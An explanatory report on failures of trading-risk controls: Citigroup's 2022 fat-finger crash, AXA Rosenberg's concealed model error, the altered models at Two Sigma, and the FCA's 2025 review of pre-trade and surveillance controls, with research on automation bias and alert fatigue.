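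As the orders entered CitiSmart, 284 alerts appeared on the covering desk's monitor within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The alerts did not block the orders, but the PRA says the monitor showed that they all came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk did not escalate the alerts. When the market fell, the desk's staff phoned Citigroup's trading desks and searched newswires for the cause while answering clients' questions. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until after the trader had cancelled the order.

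A separate risk team was watching for signs of disorderly markets. Its software, HALO, filtered out nearly all the alerts, leaving eight. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation. It received no answer and followed up four hours later.

The two regulators don't count the alerts consistently. The PRA counts 65 hard-limit warnings in the pop-up, while the FCA counts 58 blocked orders, probably because some orders broke both the value limit and the share limit. The figures for HALO are harder to reconcile. In places, both regulators say it filtered out all but eight of the 284 "information alerts", which announced large incoming orders. Elsewhere, the PRA says it filtered out 226 of 234 *suspension* alerts, which appear when CitiSmart stops an order. That also leaves eight, and the FCA also counts 226 missed suspensions, so "information alerts" appears to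 be a mistake.

The difference affects how much time the risk team lost. Alerts about large orders appeared before or just as the selling began. Suspension alerts appeared only after an order had started trading, so even an unfiltered feed of them could not have prevented the first sales.

### Four years of warnings

Citigroup had seen most of these weaknesses before. In May 2018 an exchange rejected both halves of a client's trade, a purchase and a matching sale of 3.5 million shares, because each order was too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, but did not see the rejected sale until after the exchange's closing auction. The price rose and fell back, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring software listed alerts in sequence, without ranking them by size or linking the two halves of a trade.

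In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft limits in PTE were appropriate. They warned that erroneous orders might get through and disrupt the market. The same month the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic hard and soft limits on large trades.

Three months later a trader on the same desk closed a PTE warning and sent a $12.5 million basket with price limits that a software update had applied by mistake. The loss was minor, but the trader said that people on the desk often saw this warning because of problems with market data and price limits. By then Citigroup knew that the warning appeared often, that traders clicked through it and that nobody reviewed their overrides.

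In May 2021 Citigroup's order router sent an exchange more than a million child orders for one stock, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it. A bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders four months earlier. The disabled check could not produce alerts, so the exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did. Citigroup had tested the controls in each system separately, without following an order through all the systems. A test that overrode a soft limit in PTE and followed the order through the later systems would probably have exposed some of the gaps in its controls in May 2022.

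The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announced a further fine of €12,975,000 on the group's German unit. The unit had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades* (2024). Zawya puts the UK fines at about $78 million and the German fine at about $14 million. Together they came to almost twice the trading loss, a far higher proportion than at Knight.

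Citigroup in Germany attributed the matter to "an individual error". The regulators fined the firm for failing to prepare for such an error, since people will always type numbers into the wrong field occasionally.

The crash also led ESMA to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA found their practices "often divergent and not always robust". Its resulting guidance is not binding. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA regards hard limits as mandatory and soft limits as strongly recommended.

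### How often people let mistakes through

A single incident cannot show how often people approve mistakes. Experiments give some idea, though few come from finance. Many concern *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. At Citigroup, the trader made an error of commission by accepting a wrong figure from PTE, and the risk team made an error of omission by missing suspensions that HALO had filtered out.

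The 711 warnings illustrate *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many unhelpful alerts stop reading them. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hospital staff overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been right. The paper also cites false-alarm rates of 86 to 99 per cent for systems that monitor patients. If nine alerts in ten are false, it is sensible to dismiss them quickly, but this risks dismissing the real one too. The number of overrides is therefore of little use unless somebody also checks whether they were justified, and Citigroup's auditors had found that nobody was doing so.

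Studies usually find that people follow wrong advice from AI systems in a small but significant share of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold on its advice. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more frequent.

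*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people from the US Military Academy and the general public an identification task with AI advice. The advice led them to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 to 9.0 per cent of cases, depending on the group. Neither study's figure is the chance that a person will approve a bad order. The medical study's 7 per cent is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the risk when the AI was wrong was higher.

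Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work. Citigroup's pop-up similarly made it easier to override the warnings than to act on them. A trader could override them with one click, but had to scroll through 40 screenfuls to read them and would have to build the basket again if they cancelled.

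Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts on realistic tasks, while five of the nine that did used online workers with little knowledge of the subject and no stake in the result. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate how often a professional trader would make such an error, although the Citigroup trader who clicked "OK" was a professional with a great deal at stake.

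The evidence from finance is less direct. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) asked people to advise on investments, some of them fraudulent. Most participants, 931 of about 1,200, scored highly on financial literacy, yet they endorsed 13.3 per cent of the high-risk frauds, while AI models endorsed almost none. Some participants withdrew their warnings when pressed by an investor who wanted to go ahead. The rate was about 16 per cent by their own account, but 4 to 12 per cent when a language model classified their answers. The participants were not approving trades, but the experiment gives a reason to worry that a second approver might give way to a confident colleague.

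People can also reject good recommendations. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites a study of lenders who overrode a credit model, in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured groups already better off. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice to judges, reports that judges often overrode the advice and that the first randomised trial found no effect. A trader who cancelled every order with a warning would have prevented the mistake of 2 May but left the desk unhedged on many ordinary days.

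### Why the risk screen worked

Although human approval had failed at Citigroup, a person found the error. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had correctly recorded the client's trade. The trader expected a position that would gain about as much as $1.075 billion of shares if the market rose. Instead, the screen showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, concentrated in European stocks and growing fast. The trader went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

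The same trader had looked at the −58,000,000 figure 11 minutes earlier and noticed nothing wrong. That figure only repeated what the trader had typed, so it could not reveal an input error. The risk screen showed the position that the trades had produced. The trader had a definite expectation of what that position should be, and the difference was too large to miss. The near-miss study by Leaver and colleagues is consistent with this explanation.

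Luck played a large part, though. The trader opened the risk screen to check a colleague's entry, and nothing required anyone to look at it at that moment. Without that check, the selling might have gone on for much longer. Even after the trader looked, it took three and a half minutes to stop the orders, during which the algorithm would have sold about $350 million of shares at its average pace. A kill switch that worked at the first attempt would have prevented most of those sales.

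The confirmation screen also showed a correct figure, so independent data alone does not explain the difference. But the screen appeared immediately after the trader had dismissed a long list of warnings, required only a click, and did not show the intended $58 million beside the $196 billion. The FCA criticises Citigroup for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them, but if scrolling had been compulsory, traders would probably have learned to do it quickly. It would help more to shorten the list, put the total value of the basket at the top, and separate hard limits from soft ones.

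*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less blindly on a machine's recommendation when they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A confirmation screen could apply the first finding by asking the trader to enter the intended dollar value before it displays the total. The software could then compare the two figures. On 2 May it would have compared $58 million with $196 billion and blocked the order, even if the trader had noticed nothing. This goes a little further than the retyping that ESMA recommends for soft limits, because a trader who copies a wrong total from the screen would still pass that check.

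Such a check would not catch a trader who had misunderstood the client and typed the same wrong amount twice. To catch that mistake, the firm needs a second person who works from the client's request and has the authority to refuse the trade. For trades above some size, such as the existing soft limit of $100 million, the delay would usually do little harm, although it could cost the firm a lot of money when the market is moving fast and the desk is unhedged.

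Firms can also measure whether their approval steps work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to do this for people who approve AI agents' actions, and most of it would suit a trading desk equally well. It suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change proposals, checking a sample of their decisions, and inserting wrong but harmless proposals that are blocked from taking effect. Citigroup could have occasionally sent its traders a false $1 billion basket, blocked it before it reached CitiSmart, and counted how many traders clicked "OK".

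## AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma: faulty and altered trading models

Citigroup's automatic controls compared orders with limits on size, price or speed. Such limits are of little use when the *model*, the program that decides which shares to buy, is faulty but every order looks ordinary. AXA Rosenberg, a Californian firm that managed shares for pension funds and other institutions, used a model for more than two years after a coding error disabled one of its main risk controls. Its clients lost $217 million. At Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund group, an employee allegedly altered at least fourteen models without permission, and the firm repaid clients $165 million. No published account of either case mentions an order that a size or price limit should have blocked.

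### A missing conversion

The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), which the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes a model with three parts. The alpha model rated companies on their earnings and valuation. The risk model estimated risks specific to each company and common-factor risks, which affect companies that share an industry, a country or a feature such as a high price relative to earnings. The optimizer balanced the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio for each client, largely without human involvement.

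In April 2007 AXA Rosenberg's research centre put a new risk model into use. Some of its components sent the optimizer percentages and others sent decimals, so the optimizer had to convert the decimals first. Two programmers wrote the code linking the model to the optimizer, and that code failed to make the conversion. Stempel's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* reports that court papers date the error to January 2007, presumably when the programmers wrote the code.

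A risk of 3 per cent is written as 3 in percentage format and 0.03 in decimal format. Suppose the alpha model expects bank shares to beat the market by 2 points, and the optimizer deducts 3 points for the risk of holding too many of them. The optimizer then buys no extra bank shares. If it reads the risk as 0.03, it deducts almost nothing and buys them. Real optimizers use more complicated calculations, but a risk figure a hundred times too small pushes them in the same direction. According to *In re AXA Rosenberg Investor Litigation*, a page by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, a law firm that represented the investors, the error effectively eliminated more than 54 common factors.

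The optimizer presumably still took company-specific risks into account, so it would have kept spreading money across many companies. But too many of those companies could be in the same industry. Neither a limit on order size nor a mandate that only listed the permitted shares would have blocked these purchases. By early 2009 some clients were complaining that their portfolios were doing badly and held too much in certain industries.

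### How much the clients lost

AXA Rosenberg hired Cornerstone Research, an independent economics firm, to calculate the losses. For each month in which the error affected an account, Cornerstone estimated how much extra exposure the account might have had to each common factor. It then estimated what that exposure had done to the account's return:

*effect on the month's return ≈ sum over all factors of (extra exposure × return on that factor)*

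The SEC describes this step only in words, and the formula is the usual way to calculate it. Cornerstone multiplied the effect by the money invested that month. It then assumed the client would have kept this money invested, and worked out what the account would have earned by the end of the period.

In an invented example, a $100 million portfolio has 5 percentage points too much in banks during a month when banks do 10 per cent worse than the market. The error costs the client 0.5 per cent, or $500,000. If the corrected account would have grown by 20 per cent over the rest of the period, the client is owed $600,000.

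Cornerstone's total was $216,806,864 across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios, an average of about $357,000. The total is less precise than it looks, because the extra exposures were estimates. The SEC says only that the method was "not unacceptable" to its staff. The total leaves out any portfolios that gained from their accidental bets, which is fair because one client's gain does not compensate another.

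The firm agreed to pay clients the full $217 million and the US Treasury a $25 million penalty. Charette reports that the Government of Guam Retirement Fund sued because it considered the $217 million "wholly insufficient". *Axa Rosenberg Investor Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the investors' law firms, adds that clients had paid substantial management fees while the error was in place. Four pension funds led the investors' lawsuit, which the firm settled for a further $65 million, raising the clients' compensation by 30 per cent before any deduction for lawyers' fees. The two sides negotiated that sum, so it does not show that Cornerstone's estimate was too low.

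There appears to be no public record of an insurer contributing to any of these payments, although errors and omissions insurance can cover claims by clients. AXA Rosenberg's statement on the SEC settlement does not mention insurance, but an insurer may have contributed privately. The firm's parent, AXA, is an insurance group, but any money it provided as owner would not have been an insurance payment.

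The clients' losses averaged about $7 million a month over roughly 30 months, whereas Knight lost more than that every minute. In the rough model of loss, AXA Rosenberg had a very small *r* and a very large *t*.

### Five months of silence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The faulty code goes into use |
| Late June 2009 | An employee of the research centre finds the error |
| Early September 2009 | Research staff admit the error to a team in London |
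| 24 September 2009 | The Investment Committee approves the correction, and the firm fixes its US portfolios that month |
| Late October to early November 2009 | The firm fixes the other portfolios |
| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | The firm tells the SEC |
| 15 April 2010 | The firm tells its clients |

The employee found the error while comparing the next version of the risk model with the one in use, and he wanted to fix it immediately. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) states that Rosenberg overruled him. Rosenberg had co-founded the firm and written the original model, and he was its chairman and owned or controlled 21 per cent of the business. He told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it unfixed until the next version came out. The employee asked whether the chief investment officer should know,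 and Rosenberg said no. In October a director asked the board about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in it. He later settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry.

AXA Rosenberg told clients that its Investment Committee reviewed and approved changes to the model, although the committee rarely met. When it met on 24 September, it authorised the change that fixed the error, so in a narrow sense the approval step worked. But approvers can judge only what a change's proposers show them, and some members did not know that this change corrected an error. They had no reason to ask how long the error had existed, what it had cost or whether the firm should tell its clients.

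The members would have struggled to find out for themselves. Only Rosenberg and an informal "micro group" he led had full access to the code, and nobody in the group had compliance duties. Rosenberg was also the firm's leading expert on the model, so anyone who doubted him had nobody better informed to ask.

The firm's escalation policy failed for a similar reason. Staff had to report a breakdown in risk controls to senior management if it caused an actual loss of $25,000 or a potential loss of $100,000. The error exceeded those thresholds many times over, but the research centre made only "rudimentary and limited" estimates of its effect. A dollar threshold is easy to avoid if the people who have to report a loss also estimate it. Requiring a report of any error in a model used to manage clients' money, whatever the estimated loss, would be safer.

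Concealing the error accounted for a small share of the clients' losses. If losses accrued evenly, clients lost $20 million to $30 million, or between a tenth and a seventh of the total, in the three to four months between the discovery and the fixes. This estimate is rough because the monthly loss depended on how the markets moved. Most of the losses occurred before anyone knew about the error, so earlier detection would have saved clients far more than prompt disclosure.

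The concealment probably cost the firm much more. The SEC charged the firm with misleading clients as well as having weak procedures. Stempel reports that its assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients withdrew money over the error. Some clients would have left anyway, but many might have forgiven a mistake that the firm had reported and paid for at once.

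### Two Sigma: changes after approval

In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. According to the SEC, its employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of its models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The firm also lacked adequate written policies for dealing with them and failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

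The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) identifies the employee as Jian Wu and dates the changes from November 2021 to August 2023. The SEC alleges that Wu told the firm his models' forecasts were unique, when his changes had made them largely copy those of other Two Sigma models.

A copied forecast does harm because firms combine the forecasts of many models. If a firm gives four models equal weight and one model's forecast is secretly a copy of another's, that forecast has half the weight instead of a quarter, and the firm bets more on it than intended. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes altered how much Two Sigma bought and sold, how often, and how concentrated its clients' holdings were.

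The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York has also charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the office alleges that he secretly changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them, and that he tested models on data that gave a misleading picture of how they would perform. It alleges that the firm paid him about $23 million as a result. These are only allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when the office announced them in September 2025.

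Wu said in a December 2023 court filing that researchers regularly changed models in use to fix technical problems or update data, and that no formal policy required approval, according to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*. He also said that other staff decided whether to use his models and how much weight to give them.

Wu had an interest in blaming the firm, but the SEC's findings on its policies partly support him. If researchers could change any model without asking, it is hard to say which changes were unauthorised. The main allegation, however, is that he told the firm a copied forecast was unique, which would be deceptive whether or not the change needed approval. The staff who set the weights also needed to know whether the models were still the ones the firm had tested.

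Two Sigma told clients in October 2023 that the changes had produced $450 million of gains in some funds and $170 million of losses in others. Employees had invested in the funds that gained, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Bloomberg. The SEC puts the harm to clients at no less than $165 million, which the firm repaid, but its announcements do not include the firm's $450 million figure. If that figure is right, the changes made a net profit of $280 million, and a limit on the firm's total losses would never have triggered. A firm should therefore investigate unexplained profits as seriously as unexplained losses.

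Two Sigma knew of the vulnerabilities for at least 32 months before the first alleged change. If the vulnerabilities allowed someone to alter a model after its approval, as the charges suggest, fixing them by November 2021 could have prevented clients' entire $165 million loss.

### Which controls fit a faulty model?

*Restricted write access* means that researchers can edit a test copy of a model but not the one that is trading. A separate release system installs new versions after someone else approves them. This would have blocked the alleged changes at Two Sigma, but it would not have prevented the error at AXA Rosenberg, because the programmers who made it had permission to write the code. The problem there was that too few people could read the code. A firm can let many people read a model while allowing very few to change it.

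*Two-person approval* requires someone other than the author to check a change. Two programmers worked on AXA Rosenberg's faulty code, but they wrote it together, and the SEC found that nobody independent checked their work. A reviewer who checked the units of each figure would have found the error, but one who only looked for obvious bugs could easily have missed it. Two Sigma had approved its models before Wu allegedly changed them, so a second approver would have helped only if every later change also needed approval. The approver must also choose the test data, because otherwise an author can pass the review with data that makes the model look better than it is, as prosecutors allege Wu did.

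*Version records* link each approval to an exact copy of the model. Software can compute a fingerprint of the approved files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Every morning it compares this with the fingerprint of the model in use, and if the two differ, the model cannot trade. This would probably have caught the alleged changes at Two Sigma within a day, if the fingerprint covered the parameters as well as the code. The check would cause some inconvenience, because researchers have good reasons to update models often and would need a quick approval process for routine updates.

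At AXA Rosenberg the approved model and the model in use contained the same error, so comparing their fingerprints would not have revealed it. Good records would still have shown when the error began, which matters when a firm has to calculate what it owes. The SEC required the firm to hire a consultant whose tasks included reviewing how the research centre kept old versions of its code.

In *independent validation*, people who did not build a model check that it behaves as it should. AXA Rosenberg ran simulations before it introduced the new risk model in 2007, but they did not reveal the error. Simulated portfolios can look reasonable even when one type of risk has almost no effect on them. A better test would have been to multiply the risk of one industry by ten and see whether the optimizer sold shares in that industry. In the example of the banks, the faulty optimizer would have used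 0.3 instead of 30 for the new risk. Because 0.3 is still well below the expected gain of 2 points, the optimizer would have kept buying. This test takes minutes and would very likely have revealed the error before any client lost money. At Two Sigma, a validator who compared the forecasts of all the models in use could have found the copies.

*Drift monitoring* compares a model's behaviour in use with what the firm expects. The obvious thing to watch is the return, but returns are a slow guide. If a portfolio's return usually differs from its benchmark by σ percentage points a year and an error costs it *s* points a year, the time needed to tell the error from bad luck is roughly:

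*years ≈ (2σ / s)²*

With a typical variation of 4 points, the firm would need 16 years of returns to detect an error that costs 2 points a year, and 256 years to detect one that costs half a point. AXA Rosenberg's total loss was about 0.3 per cent of the assets it managed at the end of 2009, although the affected portfolios will have lost a larger share. The difficulty of detecting such errors from returns helps explain how the firm could blame the poor results on volatile markets, as it did with one client in July 2009, when Rosenberg and others already knew about the error.

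Checking holdings is much faster, because a program can add up a portfolio's exposure to each industry every evening and compare it with the range the client expects. At AXA Rosenberg, the comparison would have needed a standard from outside the faulty version, such as the client's benchmark or the previous risk model, because the faulty version had been wrong from its first day. At Two Sigma, the alleged changes were made after the models were released, so a model's own earlier forecasts would have been a good standard.

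### Checks that the model's owners cannot switch off

All of these controls can fail if the people they are meant to check also run them. After the firm discovered Wu's first changes to the models, he allegedly made more to hide what he had done. A version record would have exposed both sets of changes, but only if he could not edit it. At AXA Rosenberg, a fingerprint that Rosenberg's group managed would have offered little protection, since the group could have approved whatever it liked.

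The concealment at AXA Rosenberg began to fail because a team outside the group was testing the model. This team, in London, reported to the chief investment officer and had been looking into clients' complaints since at least early 2009. By August it was getting close to the error, and in September research staff admitted the error. This is good evidence for giving validators a separate boss, though the team needed months to get that far and might have been quicker with full access to the code.

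Firms have a legitimate reason to refuse such access. In Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays 242m over quant coding cock up and cover up*, Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, says that quantitative managers often isolate their models from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets. But giving access to one or two validators who have signed confidentiality agreements would add little risk of a leak, and could have prevented most of the $217 million in losses to AXA Rosenberg's clients.

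Staff also need a way to report an error that their boss wants to hide. The SEC required AXA Rosenberg to let employees report anonymously to a compliance committee, and to have the head of the research centre report to the chief executive. The committee consists of senior executives from the firm's companies, so an employee might still hesitate to report one of them. The SEC (2012) later took no action against a former senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive about the error and had then helped the investigation. The agency described the cases against the firm and Rosenberg as the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. Two Sigma's $90 million settlement in 2025 also covered a violation of the SEC's rule protecting whistleblowers.

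## Ten trading firms reviewed by the UK regulator, 2025

The cases so far come from firms where something went badly wrong. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of more ordinary practice at ten *principal trading firms*, which trade with their own money rather than for clients. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. It reported weaknesses mostly in testing, documentation and compliance staff's ability to question what the algorithms did.

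The FCA began with each firm's latest self-assessment against RTS 6, the algorithmic trading rules that the UK kept from EU law. It checked whether the firm had covered every part of the rules and whether the evidence supported its conclusions. It then looked at some areas more closely by requesting data and meeting the firms. The FCA does not mention running its own tests, such as sending a dummy order to see whether a limit would block it, so its findings seem to rest largely on what the firms wrote and told it. Knight's staff had also reviewed their controls on paper and concluded that the controls complied, though an outside regulator has less reason to be lenient.

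The FCA does not name the ten firms, which were a mix of large, medium and small. It describes its findings with words such as "some" and "most" rather than numbers, so "some firms" could mean two of the ten or five.

### What RTS 6 requires

The European Commission's RTS 6 lists the limits that a firm must set but lets the firm choose the figures. The limits on value and volume must stop orders that are "uncommonly large", and each firm decides what is uncommon for it. A $2 billion limit on a single stock, like Citigroup's, stops some uncommonly large orders but lets many through.

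Other parts of RTS 6 are more exact. As soon as a firm sends an order, it must count that order towards its limits, which makes it harder for many small orders to add up unnoticed. Price collars must work over a period of time as well as on each order. The firm must also automatically block a trader's order for any instrument the trader has no permission to trade. This is the nearest thing in RTS 6 to enforcing a mandate, although permission to trade an instrument does not specify how much of it the principal wanted.

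Real-time monitoring must run whenever the firm is sending orders. The software must alert staff when one of the firm's algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic halt in trading. The firm must test its emergency contacts, including those for use outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time.

The five-second limit applies only to the alert. For the response, the Commission asks for "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure", which gives a firm some room to weigh speed against cost.

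A firm can use a kill switch selectively only if it knows which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, as RTS 6 requires. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the switch or be able to contact someone who does. The firm also needs a written policy on using the switch, which Knight did not have for its router.

Every year the firm's risk function must write a validation report on the algorithms, the controls and the firm's arrangements for approving changes. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The self-assessment must consider whichever of 35 factors apply, including the number of algorithms running in parallel, the speed of trading and the firm's reliance on outside developers.

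The firm must also test its systems and controls at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed one of Knight's problems, a risk monitor that ran late during heavy trading. The test would not necessarily have started Power Peg, because ordinary orders, even in large volumes, would not have carried the flag.

### Releasing a blocked order

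The RTS 6 exception for blocked orders is temporary, covers only a specific trade, and requires both risk staff and a designated individual. Suppose a trader wants to send a $14 million order at a firm with a hard limit of $10 million. Risk staff might confirm that the trader intended the amount and that the firm can bear the position. The designated individual then releases that order, and the limit stays at $10 million for the next one. Raising the limit to $20 million for the rest of the day would be quicker, but it would also let through any mistaken $19 million order that afternoon, so it would be hard to call it a release for a specific trade.

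The text does not define exceptional circumstances or explain what the risk function must verify. It also does not expressly require the designated individual to work outside the trading desk, although choosing the desk's own head would weaken the check. If a firm releases blocked orders every week, either its limit is too low or its staff have stopped reserving releases for exceptional circumstances. The FCA published no findings on how often the ten firms released blocked orders or who authorised the releases.

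These conditions apply to blocked orders. On a plain reading, a trader who clicks through a soft limit, as one did at Citigroup, does not have to involve the risk function or a designated individual. The legal safeguards on human override therefore cover only the orders that a firm's hard limits block.

### Stricter expectations for banks

*SS5/18* sets out what the PRA expects of the banks and large investment firms it supervises, so it probably applied to few of the ten trading firms. It took effect on 30 June 2018, according to the PRA's *Algorithmic trading* (2018). It is guidance that supplements the law, and in several places it is more specific than RTS 6.

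| Subject | RTS 6 | SS5/18 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Financial instruments | All the firm's algorithmic trading, including unregulated currency trading |
| Kill switch | Cancels any or all outstanding orders | Stops trading or locks users out, and a person must restart it |
| Testing of controls | Every year, at twice peak volumes | Before use and periodically, including the speed of the kill switch |
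| Testing of new algorithms | In an environment separate from live trading | By a competent team that did not write the code |
| Approval of changes | Someone designated by senior management reviews each material change | All relevant functions sign off the risks before approval |
| Records | Date, nature, author and approver of each material software change | The same kind of detail on every algorithm, plus an inventory of risk controls |

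The PRA also warns firms against splitting one large change into several small ones that would get a lighter review. Traders can split a large order in the same way to get it past a limit.

In the inventory of risk controls, the firm records what risk each control addresses, where it sits in the trading system and which other controls it depends on. The firm also records the control's current setting, who can change it, and how far they can change it without authorisation. One entry must show whether the control only sends an alert or changes what the algorithm can do. Knight's $2 million limit on its 33 Account neither sent an alert nor changed what the algorithm could do.

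SS5/18 also tells risk staff to consider what would happen if an algorithm or a control malfunctioned and trading continued "in an uncontrolled way". Knight's reviewers apparently never considered this. But Citigroup's London desk had been subject to SS5/18 for almost four years when it made its mistaken sale, so good expectations are not enough. The PRA expects a control on stale data, for instance, yet Citigroup's order system replaced a missing price with −1.

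Neither RTS 6 nor SS5/18 uses the terms "hard limit" or "soft limit", so ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing is still the clearest official account of the difference.

### What the ten firms did well and badly

The firms' self-assessments had improved since an FCA review in 2018. Some still left out whole subjects, such as outsourced technology and the training of compliance staff. Others contained out-of-date policies, or identified deficiencies that the firm was slow to fix. Some firms had outside auditors review their assessments, which often produced a list of improvements.

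In some firms, compliance staff knew the technology well and challenged developers before an algorithm went live. In others, they could do little to challenge developers, and some had only a weak understanding of how the pre-trade and post-trade controls worked. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for those controls, and a control without an owner is unlikely to be reset when conditions change. Citigroup raised its price limit during the pandemic and then did not review it for more than two years.

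Most firms clearly defined a *material change*, meaning one important enough to need a formal review. Some also required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Checking for misclassified changes seems more valuable because it targets the dangerous ones directly, while a manager who has to approve dozens of trivial changes may start approving them without much thought. When Knight moved Power Peg's counter in 2005, the change may well have seemed minor to the people who made it.

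Before an algorithm goes live, RTS 6 requires firms to limit its orders, its positions, and the number of instruments and venues it trades. The firms introduced algorithms slowly and cautiously, and the better firms sent small pilot trades and studied the results closely. Many firms gave an established algorithm the same review as a new one when they took it to a new market.

Pilot trades can find faults that a gradual installation like Knight's misses. If Knight had sent one small test order with the reused flag through each of the eight servers, under a tight limit, the eighth server would probably have kept sending child orders after its test order was filled. The limit would have stopped them, and staff would have known which server to check.

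Testing before the live stage was less consistent. Some firms ran their algorithms through recent periods of market stress and updated the data after each new shock. Others used too few scenarios or had no written procedures. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some had a limited understanding of how the vendor had developed them.

Many of the firms had strong pre-trade controls, but the FCA insists they also need proper testing. AXA Rosenberg's faulty model illustrates the need for such testing.

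The published findings do not cover kill switches or the speed of real-time alerts. RTS 6 requires both, and the FCA may have examined them. Evidence on these controls would have been the most useful part of the review, because the damage at Knight depended mainly on how long people took to stop the orders.

### Looking for manipulation

A manipulative order can pass every check designed to catch mistakes. In *spoofing*, a trader places large sell orders, intending to cancel them. Other traders see the orders and lower their prices, and the spoofer buys at the lower price and then cancels the sell orders. Each order may have a normal size and price, but the pattern of orders and the intention to cancel reveal the manipulation.

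Manipulation also tends to make money for the firm at others' expense, so a limit on the firm's own losses does little to catch it, as with the profitable changes at Two Sigma. Surveillance software instead searches past orders and trades for suspicious patterns. A simple rule for spoofing might raise an alert whenever someone places orders at least five times the usual size, trades in the opposite direction and then cancels the orders, all within two seconds.

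Honest traders sometimes do this too. A market maker constantly cancels and replaces its orders as prices change, so a rule broad enough to catch most spoofing will also catch a lot of normal trading. The table shows the effect for an invented firm that places 100,000 groups of orders a day, ten of them manipulative, and whose staff take ten minutes to review each alert.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
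|---|---|---|
| Manipulative groups that cause an alert | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Innocent groups that cause an alert | 0.5% (500) | 0.05% (50) |
| Total alerts | 508 | 55 |
| Alerts that are genuine | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Staff time per day | 85 hours | 9 hours |

The loose threshold catches three more cases a day but needs about eleven full-time staff instead of one or two. If the firm uses the loose threshold with only two staff, they will have about two minutes for each alert and may miss the genuine ones anyway. The FCA found a similar problem at some of the ten firms, where a few staff had to deal with a large volume of alerts.

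RTS 6 requires the software to cover all of a firm's orders and trades, including those of its clients. It must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. Staff compare a suspicious pattern with the firm's other trading, and the compliance function decides whether to report it to the exchange or the regulator. The firm must review at least once a year whether the software's rules produce too many false alerts or miss too much suspicious trading.

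Some of the ten firms looked for misconduct mainly through surveillance after trading, and tested their algorithms mostly for whether they worked. An alert the next morning comes too late to prevent the first day's manipulation, when an algorithm can repeat a pattern thousands of times and may do so without anyone having intended it. Running the surveillance rules on the simulated trades as well would be better, since that could reveal a manipulative pattern before the algorithm reached the market.

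Much of the surveillance at the ten firms was good. Many had built their own systems and adapted them to their kinds of trading. All ten regularly reviewed the risk assessment that determined which kinds of abuse the software was set to detect. Some checked a random sample of closed alerts, a sensible way to find out whether overworked staff are dismissing them too quickly.

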